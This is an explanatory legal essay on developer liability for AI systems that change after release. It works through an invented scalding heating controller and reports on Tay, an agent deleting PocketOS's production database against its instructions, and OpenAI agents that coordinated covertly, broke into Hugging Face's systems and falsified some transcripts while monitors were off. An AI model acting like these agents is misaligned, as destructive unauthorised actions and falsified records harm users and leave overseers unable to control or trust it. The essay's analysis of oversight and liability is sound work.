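# Liability for AI systems that become harmful after release, and whether developers can disclaim it

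## The question and the legal ideas needed to answer it

Liability law determines who must pay when a person's conduct, or a product, injures someone else. The rules for ordinary products are old and fairly settled, but they fit AI systems less well because some of these systems keep changing after release, which is when a developer first makes a system available to others. A system may keep learning from new data, accumulate stored memories, receive updates, or alter itself, or someone who obtains it may modify it. The phrase *post-release change* covers all of these. The *developer* is whoever builds the system (product liability law usually says "manufacturer"), and the *deployer* is whoever puts it to use, such as a hospital or a homeowner.

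Developers also differ in how much power they keep over a system after release. Many can monitor it, patch it, restrict it or switch it off remotely. Others *give up control*, meaning they deliberately end that power. Can a developer that gives up control avoid paying damages if the system later becomes autonomous and harms someone?

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) uses "autonomous" for systems whose behaviour the developer and deployer have not entirely fixed in advance, and counts partly supervised systems among AI agents too. The word implies nothing about minds or free will. For liability, it helps to distinguish more sharply between semi-autonomous systems, which need a person's approval for consequential actions, and autonomous systems, which do not. Removing the approval step makes a semi-autonomous system autonomous, even if it becomes no more capable.

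A developer might plausibly avoid liability by giving up control of its AI system. A January 2025 briefing on AI disputes from the law firm Taylor Wessing warns that a claimant may struggle to show that a developer who kept no control over the system owed any duty of care. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) takes nearly the opposite view, that testing a model before release does not free its developer from responsibility for serious risks that emerge once people use it. If giving up control does remove liability, a firm can reduce its legal risk by abandoning its customers instead of staying to fix faults.

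### The boiler case

In an invented example, a firm sells 10,000 home heating controllers in February 2027. Each one learns on the device, so units that were identical when sold can come to behave differently. For 12 months the owner approves each new setting, after which the approval step ends by design. The firm closes its update channel and tells owners that it no longer controls the system and accepts no responsibility for it.

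In month 20, one controller overheats the water by following a strategy it has learned, and the water scalds a visiting neighbour. The neighbour's loss is 400,000, in dollars or euros depending on whose law applies. Of that, 250,000 is economic loss, such as medical bills and missed wages, and 150,000 is for pain and suffering.

The neighbour is a *third-party victim*, an injured person who has no contract with the developer and accepted no terms. The controller was learning from its first day, but after month 12 the owner no longer had a veto and the firm no longer had the means to repair the controller. The firm's notice combines a statement of fact (we no longer control this) with a claim about law (we are not responsible). The claim about law may have no effect even if the statement of fact is true.

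### Contract, negligence and product liability

In a civil claim, one party (the claimant or plaintiff) demands a remedy from another, usually money. The claimant has the burden of proof, which in American courts usually means persuading a judge or jury that each element of the claim is more likely true than not.

The homeowner could start with a contract claim, which rests on a promise. By selling the controller, the firm arguably promised that it was of satisfactory quality and fit for heating a house. Taylor Wessing lists implied terms of this kind among the possible routes for claims over AI systems. The firm made no promise to the neighbour. In the nineteenth century the neighbour's claim would probably have failed, because courts largely confined product claims to people who had a contract with the seller, a restriction lawyers call privity. Sharkey recounts how a New York decision,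 *MacPherson v. Buick*, removed this restriction in 1916. After *MacPherson*, a driver could sue a car maker with whom he had never dealt, and so could a pedestrian hit by the car, who is in the same position as the neighbour.

Claims that need no contract belong mostly to tort, the law of wrongful injury. In the United States tort is largely state law, and judges built most of it case by case. Its most general claim is negligence, meaning liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer written for the US Congress, sets out what a plaintiff must ordinarily prove:

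- *Duty.* The defendant had a legal obligation to take care not to injure people in the plaintiff's position.
- *Breach.* The defendant fell short of that obligation, by acting carelessly or by leaving out a precaution.
- *Injury.* The plaintiff suffered harm of a kind for which courts give compensation.
- *Causation.* The injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between the two is direct enough for the law to hold the defendant to it.

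That last requirement depends largely on foreseeability, and the first two often do as well. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place could have anticipated harm of that general kind. In the boiler example, it is enough that a maker of water-heating equipment could anticipate scalds, even if the firm did not anticipate this particular neighbour, tap or month.

Negligence claims are easiest to make for bodily injury. Courts are much more reluctant to compensate people who suffer only financial loss or only distress. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, shows that this leaves a wide gap in protection, for example when an AI sales agent defrauds a customer. That reluctance does not apply to the neighbour's 250,000 of economic loss, because it resulted from a burn.

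Product liability, by contrast, can be *strict liability*, which does not depend on proof of carelessness. Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, makes a commercial seller liable for injury from a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if the seller took all possible care, and even if the victim bought nothing from it. The claimant must still prove that the product had a *defect*, a flaw that makes it less safe than the law requires, and that the defect caused the injury. The Restatements are summaries of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body. They bind nobody until a court adopts them, but the great majority of states have adopted this rule.

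The *Restatement (Third)* of 1998 divides defects into three types. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, like the soda bottle with a hairline crack. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, which every copy shares. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings. Strict liability for design and warning defects is less strict than the name suggests, because the test considers which risks were foreseeable and what the seller could reasonably have done about them. Sharkey notes that most courts now weigh a design's risks against its benefits, which is close to how they would decide whether a person was careless. The remaining difference from negligence is that the jury examines the product rather than what the firm's people did.

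The neighbour's most secure claim is probably ordinary negligence, which Ramakrishnan considers the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Ramakrishnan also concludes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. The boiler firm would have more difficulty than a chatbot maker arguing that it sold no product, because it sold a physical box with software inside.

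The firm will cite its notice as a defence to all of these claims. A *disclaimer* is a contract term, licence clause or notice by which a developer tries to exclude or limit its liability. The owner may have agreed to one when setting up the controller, but the neighbour did not agree to any terms.

### Why the moment of sale matters

Under older product law, liability depends on the product's condition when it left the maker. Section 402A covers a product that reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". Under the *Restatement (Third)*, the defect must exist at the time of sale or distribution. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2025), a standard jury instruction on manufacturing defects, requires the plaintiff to prove that the product had the defect when it left the defendant's possession.

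European law reaches much the same result. Under the European Union's *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), the time when the producer put the product into circulation is one of the circumstances that bear on whether it was defective, and the producer escapes liability by proving that the defect probably arose afterwards. The producer therefore bears the burden of proof on this point, whereas in the United States the plaintiff must show that the defect was present at the start.

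*Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*, a 2007 Supreme Court of Texas case excerpted by CALI, illustrates the rule. Ledesma was driving a new pickup with about 4,100 miles on it when he hit two parked cars. He said that the rear axle assembly had come apart first and caused the crash, while Ford said that the crash broke it. A jury awarded $215,380. The court ordered a new trial because nobody had told the jurors that a manufacturing defect means a departure from the maker's own specifications. It also treated the defect's presence when the truck left Ford as a separate requirement.

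The whole dispute was about inferring from the wreck what condition the truck was in when it left the factory. That is a fair approach for a truck. The maker cannot stop owners from overloading it, skipping its services or driving it into a parked car, and it would be hard to justify holding the maker liable for what they do. The design of an axle bolt also doesn't change after the truck leaves the factory, so a broken bolt is decent evidence about the bolt that Ford installed.

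### What a learning product does to the rule

The controller that scalded the neighbour contains the harmful strategy, but a unit still sealed in its box does not. If the strategy is the defect, the controller was not yet defective in February 2027, and the firm has a good defence under the older rule.

The neighbour's lawyer will argue that the defect was the design, not the strategy. The design allowed a controller to learn to produce scalding water, with nothing to prevent it and with human approval already scheduled to end. All 10,000 units had that design on the day of sale. This second reading looks stronger on the boiler facts, mainly because the firm itself built in the 12-month lapse. It would be much weaker if the danger had come from something the firm neither made nor could anticipate, such as an owner rewiring the device.

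The categories of defect are also hard to tell apart. Suppose only one controller in the 10,000 learned the dangerous strategy. This looks like a manufacturing defect because only one unit is bad, yet that unit did not depart from the firm's design, since the firm designed the units to learn. Herbosch accepts that the distinction between manufacturing and design defects does not fit AI neatly, but thinks existing law should be refined rather than replaced with a new system.

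Courts have not yet chosen between the two readings. Frank Ramos, a defence lawyer writing in the trade magazine CLM, sees merit in both, but his advice to manufacturers weighs against giving up control. He thinks their strongest defence is a record of monitoring the product and sending out corrections when its behaviour drifted. A manufacturer that shipped it and never looked again "has no answer at all". This is a practitioner's forecast that no court has adopted as a rule, though it comes from someone whose job is defending manufacturers.

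In Europe the older rule has already weakened somewhat. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, argues that a court cannot judge a constantly changing product solely by its condition when first marketed, and that the decisive fact is whether the manufacturer still controls it and can correct what it learns. (He ties such learning to "generative" AI, which seems the wrong label, since a heating controller can learn for years without generating anything and a generative model may stay fixed after release.) His reasoning explains well why a firm that keeps control should be liable. It helps less with the boiler firm, which deliberately gave up the control on which his argument relies.

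There is also little case law on the question. In 2024 the American Law Institute announced a project on *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, limited to physical harm. Its reporter, Mark Geistfeld, said at the time that there were not yet enough decisions to restate, and named the increasing autonomy of AI systems among the hard questions. Much of the answer therefore has to come by analogy from cases about trucks, drugs and machine parts.

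### The order of the questions

A lawyer deciding whether to take the neighbour's case would first ask what changed in the controller between the sale and month 20, and who could have stopped it. The lawyer would then consider which claims might fit those facts. The obvious one is product liability, first under American law and then under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which applies to products released after 8 December 2026, including these controllers. The next is negligence, based on the decision to give up control.

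The firm may respond that the AI acted on its own, a defence that California has barred by statute, or that the owner and others should bear part of the loss. It may also rely on its notice, so the lawyer must work out what legal effect disclaimers, terms of use and warnings have. Other developers give up control more drastically than by closing an update channel. They may publish a system openly, hand it over to someone else, or deploy it so that nobody can stop it, and the answers may depend on the method. If fault and defect are both too hard to prove, the neighbour needs to know whether any existing law or pending bill would impose liability without proof of fault. A developer needs to know what to do before and after letting a system change. Both sides need all of these answers to judge whether a developer can avoid liability by giving up control.

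## Establishing what changed and who could have stopped it

Before choosing a legal claim, the neighbour's lawyer needs to know how the controller changed between the firm's sale and the overheating of the water, and who could have prevented the accident at each stage. Evidence of both can disappear quickly. If the controller keeps learning after the accident, it overwrites the state it was in when it scalded someone, so the lawyer should start by asking the owner to stop using it and keep it for examination.

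An engineer then compares it with a *baseline*, a preserved copy of the system as it was at release. Most AI systems are built around a model, which turns inputs into outputs using a large set of numbers called *weights* that are set by training. The rest of the system consists of written instructions, stored memory, tools the model can operate (such as a web browser or a valve) and the ordinary software that connects everything. If someone kept the baseline, the engineer can easily check whether the weights have changed by comparing the two copies' checksums. A checksum is a short code computed from the weights, and it will almost certainly differ if even one weight does.

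A difference may have had nothing to do with the accident, so the engineer also tries to reproduce the accident. The engineer gives the baseline the same inputs that the harmful system got. If it behaves safely, the engineer adds the changed parts one at a time until the harm reappears. This is a laboratory version of the "but for" test of causation in negligence. Many AI systems respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so a single run proves little. If the baseline overheats the water in 2 runs out of 1,000 and the changed version does so in 300, the change clearly matters, but counts of 2 and 3 would not show whether it does.

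### The kinds of post-release change

The boiler controller adjusts its own weights as it runs, so comparing them with the baseline or with the weights of other units shows that it has changed. But the new weights don't show when the controller learned something or from what, unless it also saved dated copies of itself. Learning also allows the two sides to disagree about whether the defect was the original design or the strategy learned later.

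Many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools) keep the same weights in use, and their behaviour changes because their memory, instructions or tools change. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, gives the example of OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory between sessions and sends messages on its user's behalf. A note it stores in March can affect what it sends in June. The instructions and software around a model can also greatly affect its behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a test of how readily a model would compromise computer infrastructure during a security exercise. That tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and supporting software. Memory and instructions are usually readable text, so they make better evidence than weights if someone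 saved them. They also tend to have identifiable authors. The developer may have written the standard instructions and the deployer may have connected the tools, which gives a court a way to divide responsibility between them.

When a developer updates a system, version numbers and release records normally show what changed and when. But if the system runs on the developer's servers, the developer may hold the only copy of the old version. Because the developer makes the update after release, it can hardly argue that the product had left its control.

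Someone other than the developer may also modify the system, for example by retraining it on new data, removing a restriction or connecting it to equipment it wasn't designed for. The modified system then differs from every version the developer released. A large enough change may legally count as a substantial modification and shift liability to whoever made it.

A system with permission to edit files may rewrite its own instructions or code, or start a copy of itself on another computer. An investigator would look for file changes and account activity at times when no person was working. The system's changes can be hard to tell apart from a person's, because the system may be using that person's account. If the system has copied itself, switching off the original does not stop the copy. The developer has no outsider to blame for such changes, so a court is likely to ask who gave the system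 those permissions and why.

Finally, the system may not have changed at all. Suppose an owner connects a factory-fresh controller to an old boiler that lacks a temperature limiter, and the water scalds someone on the first day. The baseline would do the same in that house, so the developer cannot argue that any defect arose after release. The parties would instead dispute whether the developer should have anticipated old boilers and either designed for them or warned against them.

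Real incidents often combine several of these, so Yao sensibly proposes classifying each stage of an interaction rather than the whole incident. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Contacting people was within its task, but committing him to that payment was not. Yao would use the log of the interaction to find where the agent went beyond what the man had authorised. This works well for establishing whether an agent exceeded its task, but less well for establishing whether the system changed after release, because a log of requests and actions won't show whether the weights were the ones the developer shipped.

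Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, doubt that this kind of sorting is always possible. They argue that an agent and its user adapt to each other until, in many cases, nobody can separate their contributions. Their main concern is who counts as the author of a creative work, where every sentence may have to be attributed to someone, but they extend the point to liability. It has some force for memory that a user and an agent have built up together over months. But a court deciding an injury claim has a narrower job. It needs to know whether the harm would have happened without a particular change and who could have stopped it, and it can often answer the second question even when it can't answer the first.

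### Control over time

Control over a released system consists of the powers to observe it, update it, restrict what it may do, and shut it down. A lawyer should work out who held each power at release, at the end of human approval, and at the time of the harm. The holder may be the developer, the deployer, the user or a company that supplies computing services to any of them. Contracts, account permissions and server records will usually settle who held which power.

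Listing the powers separately is useful because people often have one without another. Someone may see a system doing damage but be unable to stop it, or may have an off switch but not know that anything is wrong. Speed also matters, because an off switch that takes an hour to reach can't prevent damage that happens in seconds.

Investigators need a record of how the system behaved at release to tell a learned fault from an original one, and a log of inputs to reproduce the accident. The claimant usually has the burden of proof, so missing records tend to help the developer, even though the developer typically decided what the system would record. Some laws now require logs, partly for this reason. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has set out what a proper investigation of a misbehaving agent needs. According to The Decoder, the list includes the ability to run the models involved,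 access to complete transcripts, and interviews with the developer's staff, none of which an ordinary claimant has at the start.

### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the standard example of an AI system that became harmful after release, but it is a weaker example than it seems. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, including Holocaust denial. Ingram (2016) quotes the company's explanation: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

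*TayAndYou*, a post on the blog Smerity.com, disputes that Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned the replies that attracted attention after its release. Many of them were almost exact repeats of older text, which suggests that they came from the training data. Tay also repeated phrases that users gave it. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it is not publicly known whether Microsoft built in that ability or Tay acquired it. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a specific vulnerability but, as The Next Web (2016) noted, did not say what the vulnerability was.

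These explanations would have different legal consequences. If the offensive text was in the training data, the fault existed at release. If Tay had a built-in function for repeating what people told it, then Tay did not change, and Microsoft had exposed it to many people who wanted to misuse it. Tay changed after release only if it adjusted to its conversations. The repeated text is good evidence of how Tay produced those replies, but it does not rule out that learning influenced others. Comparing Tay's weights at launch and at shutdown would probably have settled the matter, but Microsoft has published no such comparison.

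Control is much easier to establish. Microsoft ran Tay itself and suspended the account within 16 hours. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 times, or about 100 times a minute, which was too fast for people to have read each message before it went out. Because Microsoft kept control, we can learn little from Tay about developers who give it up. The harm was also mostly offence, which tort law rarely compensates.

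### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their bookings. The database held the live data its customers relied on. The founder described the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The database and its backups were gone in nine seconds. Nobody had requested or approved a deletion, and the agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions that the user had not requested.

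Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent had changed since its release. The case most resembles an unchanged system in a dangerous setting, because the agent could reach a credential with authority over PocketOS's whole account. When Crane asked why it had deleted the data, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That answer is striking but weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked for an explanation will generate a plausible one after the fact, and nobody has shown that this one matches the process that led to the deletion. The record of the command that Railway received is much more reliable.

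The agent was working autonomously when the loss occurred, whatever approval steps its makers advertised. ICAEW, the accountants' institute, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing. Railway could have prevented the loss. The company explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) that deletions made through its website already took effect only after 48 hours, while those made by software took effect at once. It has since applied the delay to software deletions too.

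Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a credential could do. Abdelwahab says that narrower credentials existed, though he concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. A court would care about this conflict. If Abdelwahab is right, PocketOS could have restricted the agent but did not, possibly because it did not know it could.

Railway eventually recovered the data. In the meantime, PocketOS relied on a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Because the loss was financial, courts would be more reluctant to compensate it than the neighbour's burn. The incident is good evidence that watching a system is different from controlling it, though it provides no evidence that agents become dangerous by evolving after release.

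### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face had reconstructed the events from more than 17,000 logged actions, which is far better evidence than most victims will ever have, but it could not tell which model was responsible. It had nobody to sue until OpenAI identified the agents as its own five days after the disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

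*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account. Two of the researchers are from METR and one is from the research group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, running with reduced safeguards.

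OpenAI was testing the models' cybersecurity skills at the time and had not released the main model, so that model could not have changed after release. Its behaviour had changed earlier. OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Unlike training, testing does not ordinarily alter a model's weights, and neither investigation reports that this test did. But the agents' messages to each other still affected what they did. One agent held back because the activity seemed unauthorised, then proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead. This resembles a change in accumulated instructions, though it happened in a laboratory over a few days. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the setting clearly differed from ordinary use.

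OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time. OpenAI sets out the chronology in its technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test but advised that they did not need to stop the run. |
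| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI took the affected internal service offline. Tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them to the intrusion. |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shut down the model family's workloads, locked away the weights and ended all use of the main model. |

OpenAI's automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, about a system it has since improved, but it is an awkward admission for a potential defendant because it identifies a precaution that might have worked.

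For about the first two days of the campaign, OpenAI could have ended it by stopping its tests, while Hugging Face had no intruder in its systems to remove. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports Hugging Face's corrected timings, which put the recovered campaign at about four and a half days, with only about the last two and a half inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July.

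Even this investigation had serious gaps. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. A log is poor evidence if the system under investigation can edit it. These gaps remained despite six days at OpenAI's offices, interviews with nine researchers and about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The credits alone were worth roughly as much as the neighbour's entire claim.

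### The boiler case

The neighbour's engineer has a much simpler machine to examine and, by luck, can use an unsold controller still sealed in its box as a baseline. The scalding controller's ordinary software matches the firm's last version and nobody has opened the casing, so the owner is unlikely to have tampered with it. Its weights, however, differ from the sealed unit's. When both are given the inputs from the day of the accident, only the sealed unit keeps the water at a safe temperature, so the relevant change came from learning.

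Suppose the controller also keeps a dated record of its settings. It had learned to heat the tank far above the safe limit at night, when energy was cheap, so that the water would last through the day, and it first did so in month 17. Suppose too that the firm received operating data through its update channel until the channel closed in month 12, and that the owner could switch off the heating at any time.

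| Time | The controller | The firm | The owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 (release) | Identical to the other 9,999 | Could observe, update, restrict and disable it | Could veto each new setting or switch it off |
| February 2028 (month 12) | A year of learning, with no dangerous setting on record | Closed the channel and lost all these powers | Lost the veto but could still switch it off |
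| July 2028 (month 17) | Began overheating the tank at night | Could do nothing remotely | Could switch it off but received no warning |
| October 2028 (month 20) | Overheated the water that scalded the neighbour | Could do nothing remotely | Could switch it off but received no warning |

The engineer would also like to feed the sealed unit 20 months of data from this house and see whether it learns the same strategy. If it does, the danger looks like a product of the design, and the firm could probably have found it by testing longer before the sale. But the first year's data may exist only on the firm's servers. If the firm deleted that data when it closed the channel, the neighbour loses the best available test of the design.

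It matters a good deal that the overheating began in month 17. Had it begun in month 9, the owner would have had to approve the setting, and the firm could have seen the problem in the data and corrected it, much as OpenAI could have acted on its June alert. By month 17, the owner had an off switch but no reason to use it, and the firm could not have intervened even if someone had phoned to report the problem. The firm's decision to close the channel in February 2028 was the last point at which anyone could have kept a remote remedy available.

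## Applying United States product liability law

The engineer's tests support the neighbour's account of the accident, but the firm will use the sealed unit's safe behaviour as proof that it sold a sound product. To win a product liability claim in an American court, the neighbour has to show that the controller is legally a product and was already defective in February 2027.

### Is an AI system a product?

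Strict liability applies to products but not to services. Sharkey traces the distinction to courts' reluctance to impose strict liability on professionals such as doctors and architects, who are ordinarily liable only for carelessness. She quotes a California court that defined a product as "a physical article which results from a manufacturing process". Software fits that definition badly, especially a chatbot that people use through a browser and its developer can change at any time.

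The best-known ruling on this point is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters, after her teenage son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal trial court in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead. According to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expression in it. A missing age check would be such a defect, while a character's words are arguably expression.

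The judge took Garcia's allegations as true because she was deciding only whether the case could continue. Other courts do not have to follow her ruling, because it came from a federal trial court. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, before a jury had decided whether the app was defective or an appeals court had reviewed the ruling that it could be a product.

Under *Garcia*, a complaint about a chatbot that becomes harmful after release has a better chance if it is about the chatbot's design rather than its expression. For example, a lawyer could argue that the company let the chatbot learn from strangers with no filter, rather than that the chatbot learned to say cruel things.

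Other cases may clarify more of the law. The parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. It also alleges both in negligence, which leaves them a claim if a court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. In February 2026 a California judge coordinated *Raine* with similar suits, twelve in all according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families were still litigating then, apparently without a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

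In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, let alone a defective one.

A claimant can sometimes win without a court deciding whether the harmful feature is a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes that verdict but still urges California's courts to recognise such features as products.

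The boiler firm sold a physical box, but it might argue that the box worked and that only the learned strategy, a kind of information, was at fault. That argument seems weak because the strategy isn't addressed to anyone and only operates a burner. The firm would have a better argument if the learning had taken place on its own servers as a service with a monthly fee.

### The three defect tests

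Section 2 of the *Restatement (Third)* sets a separate test for each type of defect. To prove a manufacturing defect, the claimant need only show that the product departed from its intended design. To prove a design defect, the claimant must identify a *reasonable alternative design* that would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and show that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The test for a warning defect is the same, except that the claimant must identify reasonable instructions or warnings instead of an alternative design.

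Sharkey calls the alternative-design requirement especially demanding and notes that most states have not adopted it. The majority use some form of *risk-utility test*, which weighs a product's risks against its benefits. The two approaches differ less in practice than they seem to, because the easiest way to show that a risk was not justified is to point to a cheap way of avoiding it.

A manufacturing claim does not suit the controller, which did what the firm designed it to do. A warning claim is more promising. The firm told owners that it had given up control, but nobody told them that the tank might overheat or that they should check its temperature once the approval step ended. An owner who knew that might have used the off switch. The neighbour would have to prove that the firm could foresee the danger at the time of sale, and that the owner would have read and acted on the warning.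 (Whether the firm also had to warn owners later is a question for negligence law.)

The design claim is stronger because it doesn't depend on the owner doing anything.

### Unlimited learning as a design defect

A pressure cooker sold without a relief valve may cook safely for months before a blocked vent lets the pressure build and it bursts. The missing valve made the cooker defective from the day of sale, even though the defect became apparent only when it burst.

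The same reasoning supports the neighbour's claim that the defect was in the controller's design rather than in the strategy it learned. The firm chose the controller's initial settings, its goal (warm water at low cost), the range of settings it could try, and the date on which the owner would lose the veto. If those choices allowed the controller to find and use a dangerous strategy, the danger was present at sale, and the learning in month 17 only exposed it.

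The UIC Law Library points out that continuous learning complicates the idea of a fixed design. This is a fair description of the controller's behaviour, which changes as it learns. But its learning procedure can stay fixed, and the neighbour's complaint is about that procedure.

If the capacity to learn were itself a defect, every product that learns would be defective, including ones that become safer with use, because any of them might learn something harmful. A developer would then be liable for almost any harm its system caused, which is far from what American law now provides. A design-defect claim based on learning works only if the lawyer can name a limit the design lacked and show that it would have prevented the injury. The alternative-design requirement calls for this showing, which is useful even in states that don't require it.

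The sealed unit's good behaviour is also of limited help to the firm, because it shows only how a new controller responds to the inputs of one day in October 2028. The design claim concerns what such a controller is prone to become after 20 months in a house. To find out, the engineer could run copies of the sealed unit through many simulated 20-month periods, using data from other homes if necessary.

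### Finding a better design

Suppose that the engineer does this 1,000 times and the controller learns to overheat the tank in 3 of the runs. That suggests about 30 dangerous controllers among the 10,000. If one in 30 of those seriously scalds somebody, the design can be expected to cause one injury. At 400,000 per injury, the expected loss is 40 for each controller sold. A jury could compare that figure with the cost of each alternative:

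| Alternative design | Cost per controller | Expected loss avoided per controller |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed upper limit on tank temperature | 5 | 40 |
| Remote monitoring and shutdown for the product's whole life | 15 | 20, if the firm would catch half the cases in time |
| Weights frozen after month 12 | 90 in lost energy savings | Up to 40 |

The fixed limit passes easily. Remote shutdown passes by a small margin, and would fail if the firm caught fewer than three cases in eight. Freezing the weights costs more than it saves on these invented figures, though a claimant might reply that the controller had already learned most of what was useful by month 12. Real juries seldom have figures this clear, and many would be persuaded more by evidence of a neighbour's burns than by a calculation about energy bills.

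The neighbour doesn't need to prove that the firm should have kept control of the controllers forever, which would be difficult and expensive. The neighbour only needs to show that the firm should have fitted a limit that worked without anyone's supervision. For the same reason, it is more accurate to say that the controller lacked an automatic stop than that "the system had no working stop", since the owner had an off switch in the house but no reason to use it.

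The neighbour's best theory, then, has little to do with AI. A firm that sold an ordinary water heater with no temperature limiter would face much the same claim. A general-purpose AI agent that answers email and moves money has no single quantity to limit, so its victim would have to propose a more complicated alternative design, such as requiring human approval for irreversible actions or clearing the agent's memory every month. Frozen weights might be easier to defend as an alternative there than in the boiler case. Many agents already run on weights that stay fixed between updates, so it would be hard to argue that the idea is impractical.

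Some alternative designs are already in use before the accident. Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS incident, already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, which would be good evidence that it could also have delayed deletions made by software. Its decision to extend the delay to those deletions after the incident would be less useful in court, because federal evidence rules generally bar claimants from using a later repair to prove a defect, so that defendants are not punished for fixing things.

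The time-of-sale rule still weakens the neighbour's case somewhat. The loss of the owner's veto after 12 months was part of the product from the start, so it belongs in the design claim. The closing of the update channel may not belong there, depending on when the firm decided on it. If the firm had planned the closure in February 2027, the neighbour can argue that it sold a controller designed to become unrepairable. If managers decided on it in early 2028 to save money, the controllers left the factory with a working channel, and the complaint about the firm's later conduct would be a negligence claim. The firm's internal emails would probably show when the decision was made.

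### What ordinary consumers expect

Under the older *consumer-expectations test*, which comes from section 402A, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Sharkey explains that the test developed around manufacturing defects and that the case for applying it to complicated designs was weaker. The *Restatement (Third)* dropped it for design claims, but some states still use it. California's Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that a claimant can prove a design defect either by this test or by weighing the design's risks against its benefits. If the claimant chooses the second test and shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

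The Raines rely on the consumer expectations test. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI may answer with *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which the same court limited the test to products whose minimum safety people can judge from everyday experience. It is hard to say what people can judge about a language model's safety from everyday experience, although parents might reasonably expect a chatbot not to help a child die.

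Hot water is a much easier case because everyone knows what should come out of a tap, so nobody needs an engineer to explain why the neighbour was surprised. Under the test, the neighbour also doesn't have to design a better controller.

A developer may be able to weaken a claim under the consumer expectations test by lowering expectations. If the firm had advertised the controller as an experimental machine that might do anything after its first year, an ordinary buyer would have expected less of it, and the firm would have a better defence. Under a risk-utility test, the same advertisement would hurt the firm because it would show that the firm foresaw the danger and sold the controller anyway. A developer who plans to give up control therefore can't be sure that publicizing the risk will help, and in California the claimant can choose whichever test suits the facts.

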